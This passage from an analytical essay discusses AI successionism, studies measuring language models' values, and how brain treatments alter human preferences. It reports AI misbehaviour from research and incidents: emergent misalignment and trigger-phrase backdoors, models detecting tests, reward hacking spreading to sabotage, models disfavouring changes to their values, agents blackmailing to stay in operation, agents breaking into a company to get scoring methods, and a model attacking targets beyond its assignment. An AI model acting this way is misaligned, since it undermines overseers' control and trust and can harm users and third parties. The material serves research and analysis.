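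Roden is right that nobody can ban a technology before knowing which one is dangerous. But learning about a danger is useful mainly to people who can still do something about it. Suppose that creating posthumans has an even chance of bringing a gain of 10 or a loss of 100. If people could watch what happened and reverse a bad result at a cost of 1, the attempt would be worth on average

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5

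If they could not reverse it, it would be worth

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45

They would learn the same thing in both cases. The experiment would probably be of the second kind, because posthumans, by Roden's definition, no longer need the human system, so people could not stop them by withdrawing power or spare parts.

The impasse also covers less than it appears to, because we know it would be bad for people now alive to be killed, even if we cannot tell what a posthuman life is worth. Roden accepts that some disconnections could quickly exterminate humanity. That concession undermines the reckless argument in his earlier outline, *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, that precaution requires knowing the worst case, that we cannot know it, and that we should therefore commit ourselves to radical self-alteration.

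The 2013 version is more careful, concluding only that trying to create or become posthumans is compatible with a reasonable degree of caution. That conclusion is defensible for small, reversible steps, such as a removable implant that lets a few volunteers share thoughts, but much less so for a self-sufficient superintelligence. The reviewer also worries that posthumans might be able to act and plan without being moral agents, in which case we could understand them well and still find no basis for living with them.

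### Harm, consent and a middle way

The simplest objection to many forms of succession is that people would die. One reader of *Unpicking Extinction* says it is hard to regard anyone who would murder you as a worthy successor. But the same reader sees nothing bad in humanity slowly changing into something else, given how much people already alter their bodies with surgery and hormones. The objection is decisive against a violent takeover, but it does not apply if everyone lives out a full life.

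Jan Kulveit argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that replacing humanity would in practice require force or trickery, because most people want their children to inherit the future. A person who agrees to upload her own mind cannot consent on her neighbours' behalf. Even if 99% of eight billion people accepted succession, a voluntary succession would have to leave land and resources for the 80 million who refused. Kulveit also argues that people alive today have no right to make an irreversible choice for everyone who might come later. He accepts that a much wiser humanity might one day choose succession, which is a reason to become wiser before deciding.

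He is less convincing when he says that extinction would betray the ancestors who suffered to get us here. Many of those ancestors would also have opposed religious freedom, and we do not think we betray them by having it.

In his 2024 essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, Joe Carlsmith argues that people should treat unfamiliar minds gently but should not assume that those minds will be gentle in return. He gives the example of Timothy Treadwell, who loved Alaska's grizzly bears and lived among them for many summers until one killed him. Carlsmith points out that human values include tolerance and respect for boundaries as well as preferences about how the world should turn out. People can therefore treat an AI with strange values decently, and perhaps leave it room to pursue those values, without giving it control of the whole future.

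On The Trajectory, Carlsmith described a worthy successor as a wiser civilisation in which AI helps people think more clearly, rather than a single entity that replaces humanity. This avoids most of the objections to replacement, but it depends on AIs accepting a share of resources. A machine that always sought more would treat Carlsmith's tolerance as an opportunity to take it.

### Why successionist ideas spread

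Kulveit thinks successionism may become popular whether or not it is true. Many people who build advanced AI know the argument that it could destroy humanity, yet they keep building it and want to think of themselves as good. That conflict is uncomfortable, and an idea that relieves the discomfort has an advantage over one that makes it worse. Successionism lets them believe that they are heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good.

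He expects the ideology to draw on existing ideas. Contempt for humanity makes the loss of humanity easier to accept, and the language of anti-racism makes defending humans sound like bigotry. Moravec's description of AIs as our children makes the handover seem natural, while Sutton's claim that it is inevitable makes resistance seem pointless. AI systems could also spread the idea, because a chatbot that convinces users it is conscious may win their protection.

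Kulveit's explanation is plausible, but he offers no measurements to show that discomfort, rather than argument, persuades people. A convenient motive also doesn't make a belief false, which he recognises by keeping his objections to successionism separate. Humans have an equally obvious motive to believe that they are irreplaceable. His account is most useful as a warning to people inside AI companies, who have the strongest incentive to find successionism attractive and the most power to act on it.

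He also identifies a common mistake in arguments for succession. Supporters defend the modest claim that some form of succession might be good, then treat it as support for the form that will happen if nobody intervenes. Moravec, Rees and Faggella may all be right about the modest claim, but it is no reason to feel reassured about a superintelligence that a few companies have built in a hurry.

### One future under different definitions

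Whether a future with conscious, flourishing successors and no humans is an existential catastrophe depends on how the term is defined. Like Bostrom and Greaves, Toby Ord allows for a good succession. In *The Precipice* (2020), he writes of humanity's potential but counts any new moral agents that humans create as part of humanity.

| What counts as an existential catastrophe | Flourishing successors, no humans |
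|---|---|
| The extinction of *Homo sapiens*, whatever follows | A catastrophe |
| The loss of the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life (Bostrom) | Not a catastrophe, if the successors fulfil that potential |
| The loss of humanity's potential, with new moral agents included (Ord) | Not a catastrophe, if the successors are moral agents and fulfil that potential |
| The loss of most of the future's value from an impartial point of view (Greaves) | Not necessarily a catastrophe |
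| The loss of most of what present humans care about | A catastrophe for anyone who cares mainly about humans, but perhaps not for Faggella |

The first row is less simple than it looks. *ARCHES* asks whether humanity would be extinct if no biological humans remained but emulations of them carried on. Someone who says no must then decide how much the emulations could change before humanity counted as extinct.

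None of these definitions depends on how humans disappear. *Unpicking Extinction* credits Torres with distinguishing the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Humans might dwindle over a thousand years by freely choosing to have fewer children or to upload themselves, or machines might kill eight billion people in a week. The second would be the worst crime in history, but Bostrom's definition would count neither as an existential catastrophe if the same successors then flourished for just as long.

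## How different are the values of today's AI systems?

Whether AI could be a tolerable neighbour or a worthy successor depends largely on how much its values differ from human ones. Researchers can now partly test this by asking language models what they prefer and observing how they act. So far, the values found look more like a lopsided selection of human values than an alien goal such as computing pi. But the measurements are rough, and a model's answers may predict its behaviour poorly.

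### A scale built from forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 language models pairs of these descriptions and asked which state each model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". "Prefer" here means only that a model picks one option more often than the other.

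There are 500 × 499/2 = 124,750 possible pairs, so a program selected the most informative ones. Mazeika and colleagues repeated each question and swapped the order of the options. A model that always picks the option listed first therefore chooses each one half the time, which they count as indifference.

They then looked for a utility function, a set of numbers in which a preferred outcome has a higher number. Because models do not always give the same answer, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The predicted chance that a model chooses x over y is

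P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y))/√(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ turns the fraction into a probability using the bell curve. If x and y have average utilities of 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the fraction equals 1 and the model should choose x about 84% of the time. When one set of numbers predicts nearly all of a model's choices, its preferences are coherent.

More capable models were more coherent. One test of coherence is how often a model's preferences form a cycle, like those of the agent that kept paying to swap drinks. Comparing three options in pairs can produce eight patterns of choices, two of which are cycles, so a model that chose at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time. They also tended to value a gamble at close to the average utility of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting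 to save from a burning museum, they named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, more accurately in larger models.

Some of the preferences alarmed the researchers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AIs above that of some people.

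Mazeika and colleagues also tested how models ranked futures in which their own preferences had changed. For example, if a model ranked a cure for malaria above a chess title, they could add a future in which it ranked the title higher. Larger models ranked such futures lower, especially when the reversed preference was strong. The researchers call this a decline in corrigibility, but accept that it does not show models resisting correction. The pattern isn't necessarily bad, since a kind person would also dislike the prospect of becoming cruel. More reassuringly, larger models were more averse to gaining power by force.

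The exchange rates between lives need particular care. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for the utility of saving N lives:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

The number a measures how much the model responds to the number of lives, and b measures how much it favours the country. If a is the same for two countries, N₁ lives in one are worth as much to the model as N₂ lives in the other when

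N₁/N₂ = e^((b₂ − b₁)/a)

A gap of 2.3 between the two values of b gives an exchange rate of ten to one when a is 1, but a gap of only 0.23 gives the same rate when a is 0.1. A model that barely responds to the number of lives can therefore have a lopsided exchange rate even if nationality influences it only slightly.

Later work has found coherent preferences in newer models. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) applied the same method to OpenAI's GPT-5.1, using 144 descriptions of how an AI might teach. He asked about every pair ten times and found that 99.78% of the model's preferences were free of cycles. But the descriptions included good, neutral and bad versions of each teaching principle, so a model that could recognise good teaching would rarely contradict itself.

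GPT-5.1 mostly agreed with a panel of education experts when the experts agreed with one another, but it took sides when they were divided. For example, it favoured emotional responsiveness, though only one of the 17 experts preferred an AI that supported distressed students directly to one that referred them to a person. Eight others thought both approaches had their place. The model's opinion was therefore well within the human range, but a teacher using it might not realise that it was taking a side.

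*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes another test, in which the researcher Seror gave about 40 models a series of moral dilemmas. At least one model from each major developer chose as if it had a fairly stable moral utility function, but this doesn't show that most models do.

### Preferences that change with the wording

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that GPT-4o had treated nationalities unequally because it was forced to choose. They asked it to compare lives in 11 countries, with and without the option to answer "No preference". It again valued the countries unequally when it had to favour one side, but answered "No preference" in 100% of comparisons when it could.

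This does not prove that GPT-4o is unbiased. Prejudiced people often tick "no preference" too, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model might deny favouring one country if asked directly. The most likely explanation is a weak bias that appears only when the model has no neutral answer. Such a bias could matter if an agent had to ration medicine, but it is very different from a goal that the agent would actively pursue. Khan and colleagues also tested only one model on this question and did not retest its preferences about its own well-being or about changes to its values.

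The same researchers also gave five leading models 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. Reversing the order of the possible answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). In another experiment, models rated job applicants' cover letters that expressed different cultural values. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before rating them significantly changed the ratings on three of the six cultural dimensions tested.

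People's answers also depend on how a survey is worded. A fairer test would compare the shift in the models' answers with the shift in people's answers after the same change, rather than with differences between countries. Even so, an attitude is unlikely to be a deep commitment if it changes when the answer options are listed in reverse order.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Mazeika and colleagues kept the wording much the same and found one consistent ranking, while Khan and colleagues varied the wording and found that the answers changed. A model could rank options coherently under each wording but differently from one wording to another, and nobody could then say which ranking was really its own. To show that a model has a stable value, researchers would need to find the same preference under many wordings, and preferably in its actions too.

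### Distance from people

A much larger study, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026), scores both models and people on Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security, tradition, power and benevolence. The scores are based on answers to 242 questions from the World Values Survey, which about 95,000 people answered between 2017 and 2022. Zhang and colleagues asked 106 models the same questions in 625 imagined situations, which varied economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social rank. Each model answered about 150,000 queries.

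The scores place each person or model in a ten-dimensional space, and the distance between two of them measures how much their values differ. The average distance between people is 0.527. Zhang and colleagues also sorted people into five groups with similar values.

| Model or group | Distance from the human average |
|---|---|
| Centre of the most extreme human group | 0.691 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.608 |
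| GPT-5 | 0.974 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.505 |
| Average for closed models | 0.984 |
| Average for open models | 0.752 |

Of the 12 closed models (those the public cannot download) that Zhang and colleagues list individually, nine were closest to the most extreme human group, although six of those nine were versions of GPT. This group, about 10.5% of people, scores high on excitement, independence and power. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training has compressed the variety of human values into an "idealized value core". They suspect that raters and training texts reward the values that people describe most favourably.

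They also claim that most models lie outside the range of human values, partly because most are further from even the nearest country than any two countries are from each other (at most 0.484). This comparison is unfair to the models because averaging over a whole country hides the people with unusual values. The average distance between two individuals is greater than the largest distance between two countries, so many ordinary people would probably fail the same test. Stronger evidence is that closed models are, on average, further from the human average than the centre of the most extreme group is, although some members of that group must also lie further out than its centre.

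A system can be far away on this map without having radically different values. Someone may care much more about excitement and independence than about tradition, but most people can see the point of both. The survey could not have revealed a truly alien value, because all ten dimensions are human values. A machine that wanted to make the Earth's surface smooth could answer all 242 questions as a cheerful, open-minded person would. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that surveys designed for humans may miss non-human values, and that they mainly used English prompts.

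The study also finds that about half of the models it analyses in detail gave less varied answers than any national group. But a model is in some ways a single respondent, and any one person's answers would also vary less than a nation's. The lack of variety still matters, because one model can advise millions of people. If a million people asked the same model whether to leave a dull job, most of them might hear much the same opinion, whereas their friends would give them a wide range.

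Different models, however, are less alike than the study's maps suggest. Doubao 1.5 is 0.536 from the human average and Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.505 from it, so the two models must be at least

1.505 − 0.536 = 0.969

apart, which is almost twice the average distance between people. The maps squeeze ten dimensions into two by a method that can make clusters look tighter than they are.

Zhang and colleagues expect values to become more concentrated as models improve, and later GPT models formed tighter clusters than earlier ones. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the newest models they list, gave the most varied answers and were closer to the human average than most closed models. The concentration of values may therefore come from how particular companies train their models rather than from capability.

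The measured distance also depends on the prompt. Khan and colleagues asked models to answer as people from particular countries would. With one prompt, the distance between models and people was on average 6.1 times the distance between people in different countries. With an optimised prompt, the ratio fell to 1.9. Under both prompts, a country's opinions were closer to those of people in other countries than to those of a model imitating them.

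When Zhang and colleagues described situations with more social pressure, the models' scores for power, pleasure and excitement changed a good deal, but their scores for benevolence and concern for all people barely changed. This stability is reassuring only if the scores predict how a model behaves. They may partly measure which character the model is playing, since a prompt written to raise a Qwen 2.5 model's score for power moved it from 0.44 to 0.85.

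### How one bad habit can spread

A prompt changes a model's character for only one conversation, but further training can change it permanently. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without warning the user. They then asked it a selected set of open questions unrelated to programming. The retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did. Some of these answers recommended dangerous actions to users, and some said that AI should enslave humans.

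In a comparison, the assistant wrote the same code, but users had asked for flawed code to use in teaching a computer security class. Training on these examples did not have the same broad effect, so the flawed code was not enough by itself to cause the change. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly harm its user, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere.

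Other researchers soon got similar results. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and each kind of training led to hostile answers on other subjects. OpenAI researchers found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o associated with morally dubious characters in its training texts. Strengthening the pattern made the model behave worse, and extra training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour.

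In November 2025, Anthropic reported that the problem could also arise from an ordinary training fault. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to sabotage some safety research without being trained to. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated but was much less likely to misbehave elsewhere, presumably because the cheating no longer implied that it was a dishonest assistant.

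These results suggest that a model's values are connected, so developers who change one may accidentally change others. Zhang and colleagues cite Betley's experiment as a reason to adjust a model with prompts where possible, and to retrain it only for values that prompts cannot shift. Training a model in one good habit might also encourage others, which would help developers, but these experiments mostly concern bad habits.

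The bad values that emerged were also very human. An AI that wants to enslave humanity is a stock character in science fiction, and secretly harming a customer is an ordinary human vice. Emergent misalignment therefore gives some support to the view that models take their values from human writing, but it also shows why that is not enough to make them safe. The retrained GPT-4o didn't express these bad values consistently, giving harmless answers about 80% of the time even on the selected questions.

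### Wrong goals or no steady goal

A model that is hostile in one answer and helpful in the next may have no steady goal at all. Hägele and colleagues separated models' consistent errors (bias) from their scattered ones (variance) and found that errors became more scattered the longer the models reasoned. This seems to conflict with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that preferences become more coherent as models improve. But Mazeika and colleagues mostly had models answer with a single letter, whereas Hägele and colleagues also studied long chains of reasoning and action. When Hägele and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 an open question about being disconnected, it responded differently almost every time. A model may rank outcomes consistently and still fail to follow that ranking throughout a long task.

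A small experiment by Hägele and colleagues suggests how this could happen. They trained networks of various sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but their bias fell faster. They learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. If more capable AI agents develop in the same way, many of their failures will come from pursuing the right goal inconsistently rather than from pursuing a wrong one. However, the task in this experiment is far simpler than anything that would threaten civilisation.

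Developers can also reduce scatter. Averaging E independent answers divides the variance by E but leaves the bias unchanged. Suppose that a model's squared bias is 2 and its variance is 6, so that variance makes up 75% of its error. Averaging six answers would reduce the variance to 1, which is only

1/(2 + 1) ≈ 33%

of the remaining error. The system would make fewer mistakes, but more of them would be consistent.

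An agent usually cannot average its actions in the world, because it cannot unsend an email or restore a deleted file. But it can make several plans before it acts, or have other agents check its work. Hägele and colleagues expect other methods of correcting errors to reduce scatter too. Companies have a commercial incentive to develop such methods because they want agents that can finish long tasks. The incoherence of today's systems may therefore give less protection than it seems to.

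Even a perfectly consistent model would fail if its developers had rewarded the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues think the targets in their tasks were clear and appropriate. They worry that where targets are badly specified, that mistake would cause most of the remaining error as models improve. Their finding is therefore weak evidence against the possibility that an AI will reliably pursue something its developers rewarded by accident.

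### Motives in the 2026 incidents

Most of the misbehaving models Carlsmith knew of in November 2025 had recognisable aims, not strange long-term ones. Some seemed to switch between familiar characters, and a few might have begun to pursue power or survival for its own sake after it proved useful. He warned that the pattern "could change fast".

Safety tests from the same period fit his description. Pierucci and colleagues summarise simulations in which leading models worked as agents inside a company. Some resorted to blackmail when it would help them achieve their apparent objective or stay in operation. Both motives are easy to understand, since employees have blackmailed people for similar reasons.

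The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are a more serious test, because they attacked a real company. METR judged in its August report that they were mainly after the scoring method, not the answers. The most natural explanation is that they wanted a high score and expected that knowing the method would help, much as a student might break into an office to read the marking scheme. But their actions are also compatible with them having come to care about the scoring process itself, which would be a little closer to the strange motives that Yudkowsky and Soares predict.

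*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* identifies the pursuit of reward as the most notable candidate for an unintended AI motive. It points out that this motive might take few resources to satisfy, because developers could give the AI the high score it wanted. But an AI that wanted to guarantee itself high scores forever might still try to control whoever awarded them.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The Next Web reported in September that, in a simulation with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs.

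These figures show how often the models went beyond their assignments, but not why. An agent determined only to finish its task might attack the same targets as one that wanted access for its own purposes. Astra stayed within its assignment in about 71% of runs, so it does not appear to have had a fixed intention to attack. The difference between the two models is worrying, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

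Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release the model, so it presumably took the problem seriously. But the report describes a failure to respect limits, which is little evidence of what the model was trying to achieve.

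Carlsmith's observation about motives therefore still held in early October 2026, at least for incidents that companies and testers had made public. Pierucci and colleagues also cite a review that found no clear example of fully intentional power-seeking. They think this is probably because current systems are not yet sophisticated enough, rather than because the theory is wrong.

A further reason for caution is that investigators learn about models' motives largely from what the models write in human language, which makes motives that fit human concepts much easier to find than those that don't. An agent might give a familiar explanation for an action that really came from a process people have no word for.

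A recognisable aim can also be part of a radically different set of values. A person who wants a good test score usually cares more about respecting other people's property and not hurting anyone. An agent that attacks a company to learn about its marking scheme might care about property, but very little. Such an agent would have familiar values in proportions that people could not live with, like the being that would give up all liberty for one more month of life expectancy.

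### What tests of present models can reveal about future ones

The simplest way to predict how a much more capable AI would behave is to extend present trends, but those trends have conflicting implications for safety. In Mazeika and colleagues' tests, more capable models were more opposed to changes to their values, which would make them harder to correct, but also more averse to coercive power, which would make them safer. Nobody knows whether either trend will continue or which would matter more. Zhang and colleagues found that values shifted between successive versions in the same model family, so even the next version may differ from the one researchers have tested.

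A good record in tests also rules out less than people might expect. Suppose that a model misbehaves with probability p in each test, and that the tests are independent. The chance that it passes all of n tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A model that misbehaves 0.3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 1,000 tests. A model that passes them all therefore probably misbehaves less often than three times in a thousand. But a model that misbehaves once in 100,000 times would be almost as likely to pass them all as one that never misbehaves, and that difference matters a great deal for an agent that acts millions of times a day.

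This calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere, but Pierucci and colleagues cite evidence that models can detect tests and change their behaviour. More capable models will probably be better at this, so good test results will be weaker evidence about the models that could do the most harm.

Training methods also change. Salib and Goldstein (2025) argue in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* that models might drift away from the roughly human goals they absorbed from text as developers reward them for solving problems with checkable answers. If so, studies of models that mostly imitate people would provide little evidence about models that have learned mainly by trial and error. The value surveys described here do not measure this drift by directly comparing the two kinds of training, although such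 a comparison should be possible.

Testing one model at a time can also miss what happens in a group. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a community of 25 GPT-4o agents that had to share work and resources to survive. The researchers used prompts to strengthen or remove one value at a time. When they removed benevolence from every agent, the community quickly collapsed. The outcome changed abruptly when only about a quarter of the agents lacked it, and testing a single agent would have revealed little about that threshold. The researchers chose both the values and the rules of survival, so the simulation shows only that a change in some agents can alter the outcome for the whole group.

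Failures in present models are more informative than successes. Betley and colleagues' experiment shows that training on a narrow task can have broad effects, and developers of more capable systems would be foolish to assume that theirs are immune. Researchers can also use present models to check how good their tests are. In another version of the experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to become hostile only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. Without the phrase the model seemed normal, so anyone who did not know it would probably have judged the model safe. If researchers cannot find a hidden motive that their colleagues planted in a present model, they have little reason to trust the same tests on a far more capable one.

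## Do changes to the brain change what people value?

Nobody has received a large mental enhancement, so the best evidence about augmented humans comes from medicine. Some treatments for brain diseases act on circuits that make things feel rewarding, and a minority of patients have begun to gamble, shop or listen to music in ways they never had before. Most of the known changes are limited, and researchers have seldom tested whether the patients' values changed.

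Suppose a grandmother stops visiting her grandchildren after such a treatment. Her mood may have changed, so that she still loves them but is too depressed to go out. Her self-control may have weakened, so that she sets off for their house but gives in to the urge to gamble at a casino on the way. Or her values may have changed, so that she no longer cares about them. The grandchildren would see the same thing in each case, but critics of radical enhancement, such as Agar, are mainly concerned with changes in values.

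### A new taste in music

In deep brain stimulation (DBS), surgeons place thin electrodes deep in the brain and connect them to a battery-powered stimulator under the skin, which sends electrical pulses. Doctors can adjust the pulses or switch them off. Ineichen, Baumann-Vogel and Christen estimate in *Deep Brain Stimulation* (2016) that more than 100,000 patients had been treated over the previous 25 years. Many have Parkinson's disease, which makes movement slow, stiff and shaky.

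One of the best-documented changes in what a patient enjoyed involves another illness, obsessive-compulsive disorder. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes Mr B., who had had the disorder for 46 years. In December 2006, surgeons implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. Within six months of treatment, his score on a standard symptom scale fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). He felt so confident that he called himself "Mr. B. II".

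Mr B. had never cared much about music, and for decades he had liked the same few artists, above all the Rolling Stones. About half a year after the operation, he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. For years afterwards he listened to almost nothing but Cash, and he didn't tire of him. But whenever the stimulators ran down or were accidentally switched off, he ignored Cash and played his old favourites again.

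Because the preference came and went with the current, this case is much stronger evidence than most single cases. But it was not a blinded experiment, and the stimulation may have worked indirectly. Mr B. imagined himself as the hero of a film when he listened, and Mantione and colleagues suggest that the songs may have suited his new self-confidence. If so, the stimulation changed his mood and self-image, which in turn changed his taste. Either way, he came to enjoy something new for its own sake, though a love of Johnny Cash is well within the range of human tastes.

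### How often patients change

*Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble* (Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen, 2018) argues that ethicists had come to treat personality change as an established effect of deep brain stimulation (DBS) when the evidence was thin. The paper reviewed more than 1,535 articles. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* (Kubu, Ford and colleagues, 2019) reports that 21 of the 64 papers with relevant data identified personality changes, and that Gilbert and colleagues judged only 8 of those 21 to offer significant evidence. Exaggerating the risk may frighten patients into refusing an operation that would help them, but a shortage of good studies does not show that the changes are rare.

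A better study has since followed patients from before the operation. In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (2024), Merner, Frazier and colleagues asked people with Parkinson's disease which three of their characteristics they most feared losing. Many named traits such as humour or optimism. Before surgery, and again 6 and 12 months after it, the patients and their care partners, usually spouses, rated how strongly the patient showed each characteristic.

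After six months, 4 of the 49 patients who completed the study had clearly lost some of a characteristic they valued, and 23 had clearly gained. Their partners' ratings showed 4 patients losing and 21 gaining. Average scores moved back towards how patients remembered themselves at an earlier time, so the treatment may have restored people more than it changed them. An enhancement given to a healthy person would have no such loss to reverse.

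Four patients in 49 is about 8%, but with so few patients the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 20%. The study also had no comparison group, so some of the losses may have come from the disease. Patients rated how much of a trait they had, which is different from how much they cared about it, since someone could become less funny and still care about being funny.

Kubu and colleagues came closer to measuring values by asking patients to rank their goals, such as continuing to work or going to a grandson's football games, before and after DBS. Most patients changed the order somewhat within three months, but they still wanted to be with their families, to work and to contribute something. The small changes in rank were unrelated to how much the treatment had helped with each goal. Kubu and colleagues conclude that DBS "did not change what participants value most".

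That conclusion is probably right for most of these patients, but the argument for it is incomplete. Even if the new rankings did not depend on the benefits of treatment, they might have depended on the stimulation itself, which could affect motivation in another way. The patients also chose their own goals, and a person can keep naming "family" first while caring about it less.

Other studies have found some changes for the worse. *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* reports that 40 patients scored lower on persistence three months after surgery, and that their relatives thought they planned ahead less. In interviews for *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, a few patients and relatives described someone becoming more selfish, impatient or withdrawn. Some of these changes faded within months, but others lasted.

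When people with Parkinson's disease change after deep brain stimulation (DBS), it is hard to tell what caused the change, because the disease itself damages circuits involved in emotion and motivation. *Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function* (Arten and Hamdan, 2025) compared 23 patients with DBS, 23 who took only drugs and 23 healthy people. Of five broad personality traits, the DBS group differed from both other groups only in extraversion, which was lower. But the DBS patients had been ill for an average of 17 years, compared with about 9 for the drug group, and nobody had tested them before surgery. Their longer illness might explain the difference.

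### Drugs that make people gamble

The clearest evidence that a treatment can change what people pursue comes from drugs. The brain uses dopamine, a chemical, to control movement and learn what is rewarding. Parkinson's disease destroys many of the cells that make dopamine, so doctors often prescribe dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate its effects.

The DOMINION study, led by Daniel Weintraub, examined 3,090 patients with Parkinson's disease. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, the researchers selected them at random during routine visits to clinics in the United States and Canada, and interviewed them about four kinds of compulsive behaviour. A conference report by MDedge gives these rates:

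| Current disorder | Patients taking a dopamine agonist | Patients not taking one |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsive gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Any of the four | 17% | 7% |

If the drugs caused the whole difference, they produced one extra case for every ten patients who took them. The study cannot establish that they did, because it examined everyone only once and the drugs were not assigned at random. For example, doctors may prescribe agonists more often to younger patients, who may be more prone to gambling anyway.

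Other evidence makes it likely that the drugs cause much of the difference. The compulsions typically fade when doctors reduce or stop the medication. In *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, a Spanish study of 613 patients, the risk rose with the dose. Doctors also give dopamine agonists to people with pituitary tumours, who do not have Parkinson's disease. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on impulse-control disorders* combined 14 studies of such patients and found the odds of a disorder were about 2.4 times higher among those who took the drugs. The link was significant for sexual behaviour and for punding, the compulsive repetition of pointless tasks, but not for gambling or shopping.

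Estimates of how many patients have such problems depend heavily on what researchers count. *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, found that about 45% of people with Parkinson's disease reported at least one compulsive behaviour, but that figure included excessive hobbies and overuse of their medication. Only 4.2% reported compulsive gambling, which is close to the DOMINION figure for patients on agonists.

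### Pursuing something without valuing it

A man who never gambled before taking the drug and now loses his savings on slot machines may not value gambling. If he is ashamed and begs his wife to hide his bank card, the drug has weakened his self-control or given him a craving, but his values are much the same. If he thinks he has finally discovered how to live, his values may have changed as well as his behavior. The DOMINION rates do not distinguish between these two cases.

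A small experiment suggests one way to tell a change in values from a loss of self-control. *In Parkinson's disease dopaminergic medication and deep brain stimulation* describes tests of 20 patients with their drugs and stimulators on and off. With both on, patients were worse at holding back a hasty response. But neither treatment changed their choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, a task that comes closer to measuring preference than self-control. Twenty patients are too few, though, to rule out a modest effect on those choices.

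DBS can also relieve the compulsions that drugs cause, because patients often need less medication after the operation, but it seems to cause compulsions in some other patients. *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*, a German medical guideline, cites a study of 217 patients treated with DBS. Of the 23 who had a compulsive disorder beforehand, 22 had fully recovered a year later, but 8 patients developed a new one.

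Mood can be just as hard to separate from values. *No going back?* discusses a patient with Parkinson's disease who became manic under stimulation and was no longer competent to make decisions. With the stimulator off, he was competent again but could barely move. In that state, doctors asked him whether he wanted to live in a nursing home with the stimulator off or in a psychiatric ward with it on, and he chose the ward.

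He may have chosen this only because he dreaded being unable to move, so his choice does not show that he valued mania. But his case does show an advantage of a device that doctors can switch off: the person can judge the altered state from outside it, which a genetically enhanced child could never do. If doctors had asked him while he was manic, nobody could have known whether the answer was his own or a product of the stimulation.

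### Magnetic pulses and moral judgement

Researchers have also temporarily altered healthy people's moral judgements. Liane Young and colleagues (2010) used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head produces pulses that briefly disrupt the brain tissue beneath it. They targeted the right temporoparietal junction, an area above and behind the right ear that helps people work out what others believe and intend.

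Their participants judged stories about people who caused harm or tried to. In a typical story, a woman puts white powder in her friend's coffee, thinking it is poison, but it is sugar and the friend is fine. Most people condemn her for what she meant to do. Participants judged such failed attempts more permissible after stimulation of this area than after stimulation of a control area. The experiments were small and found a shift in degree on a rating scale, so they don't precisely estimate how far anyone's moral judgement can move.

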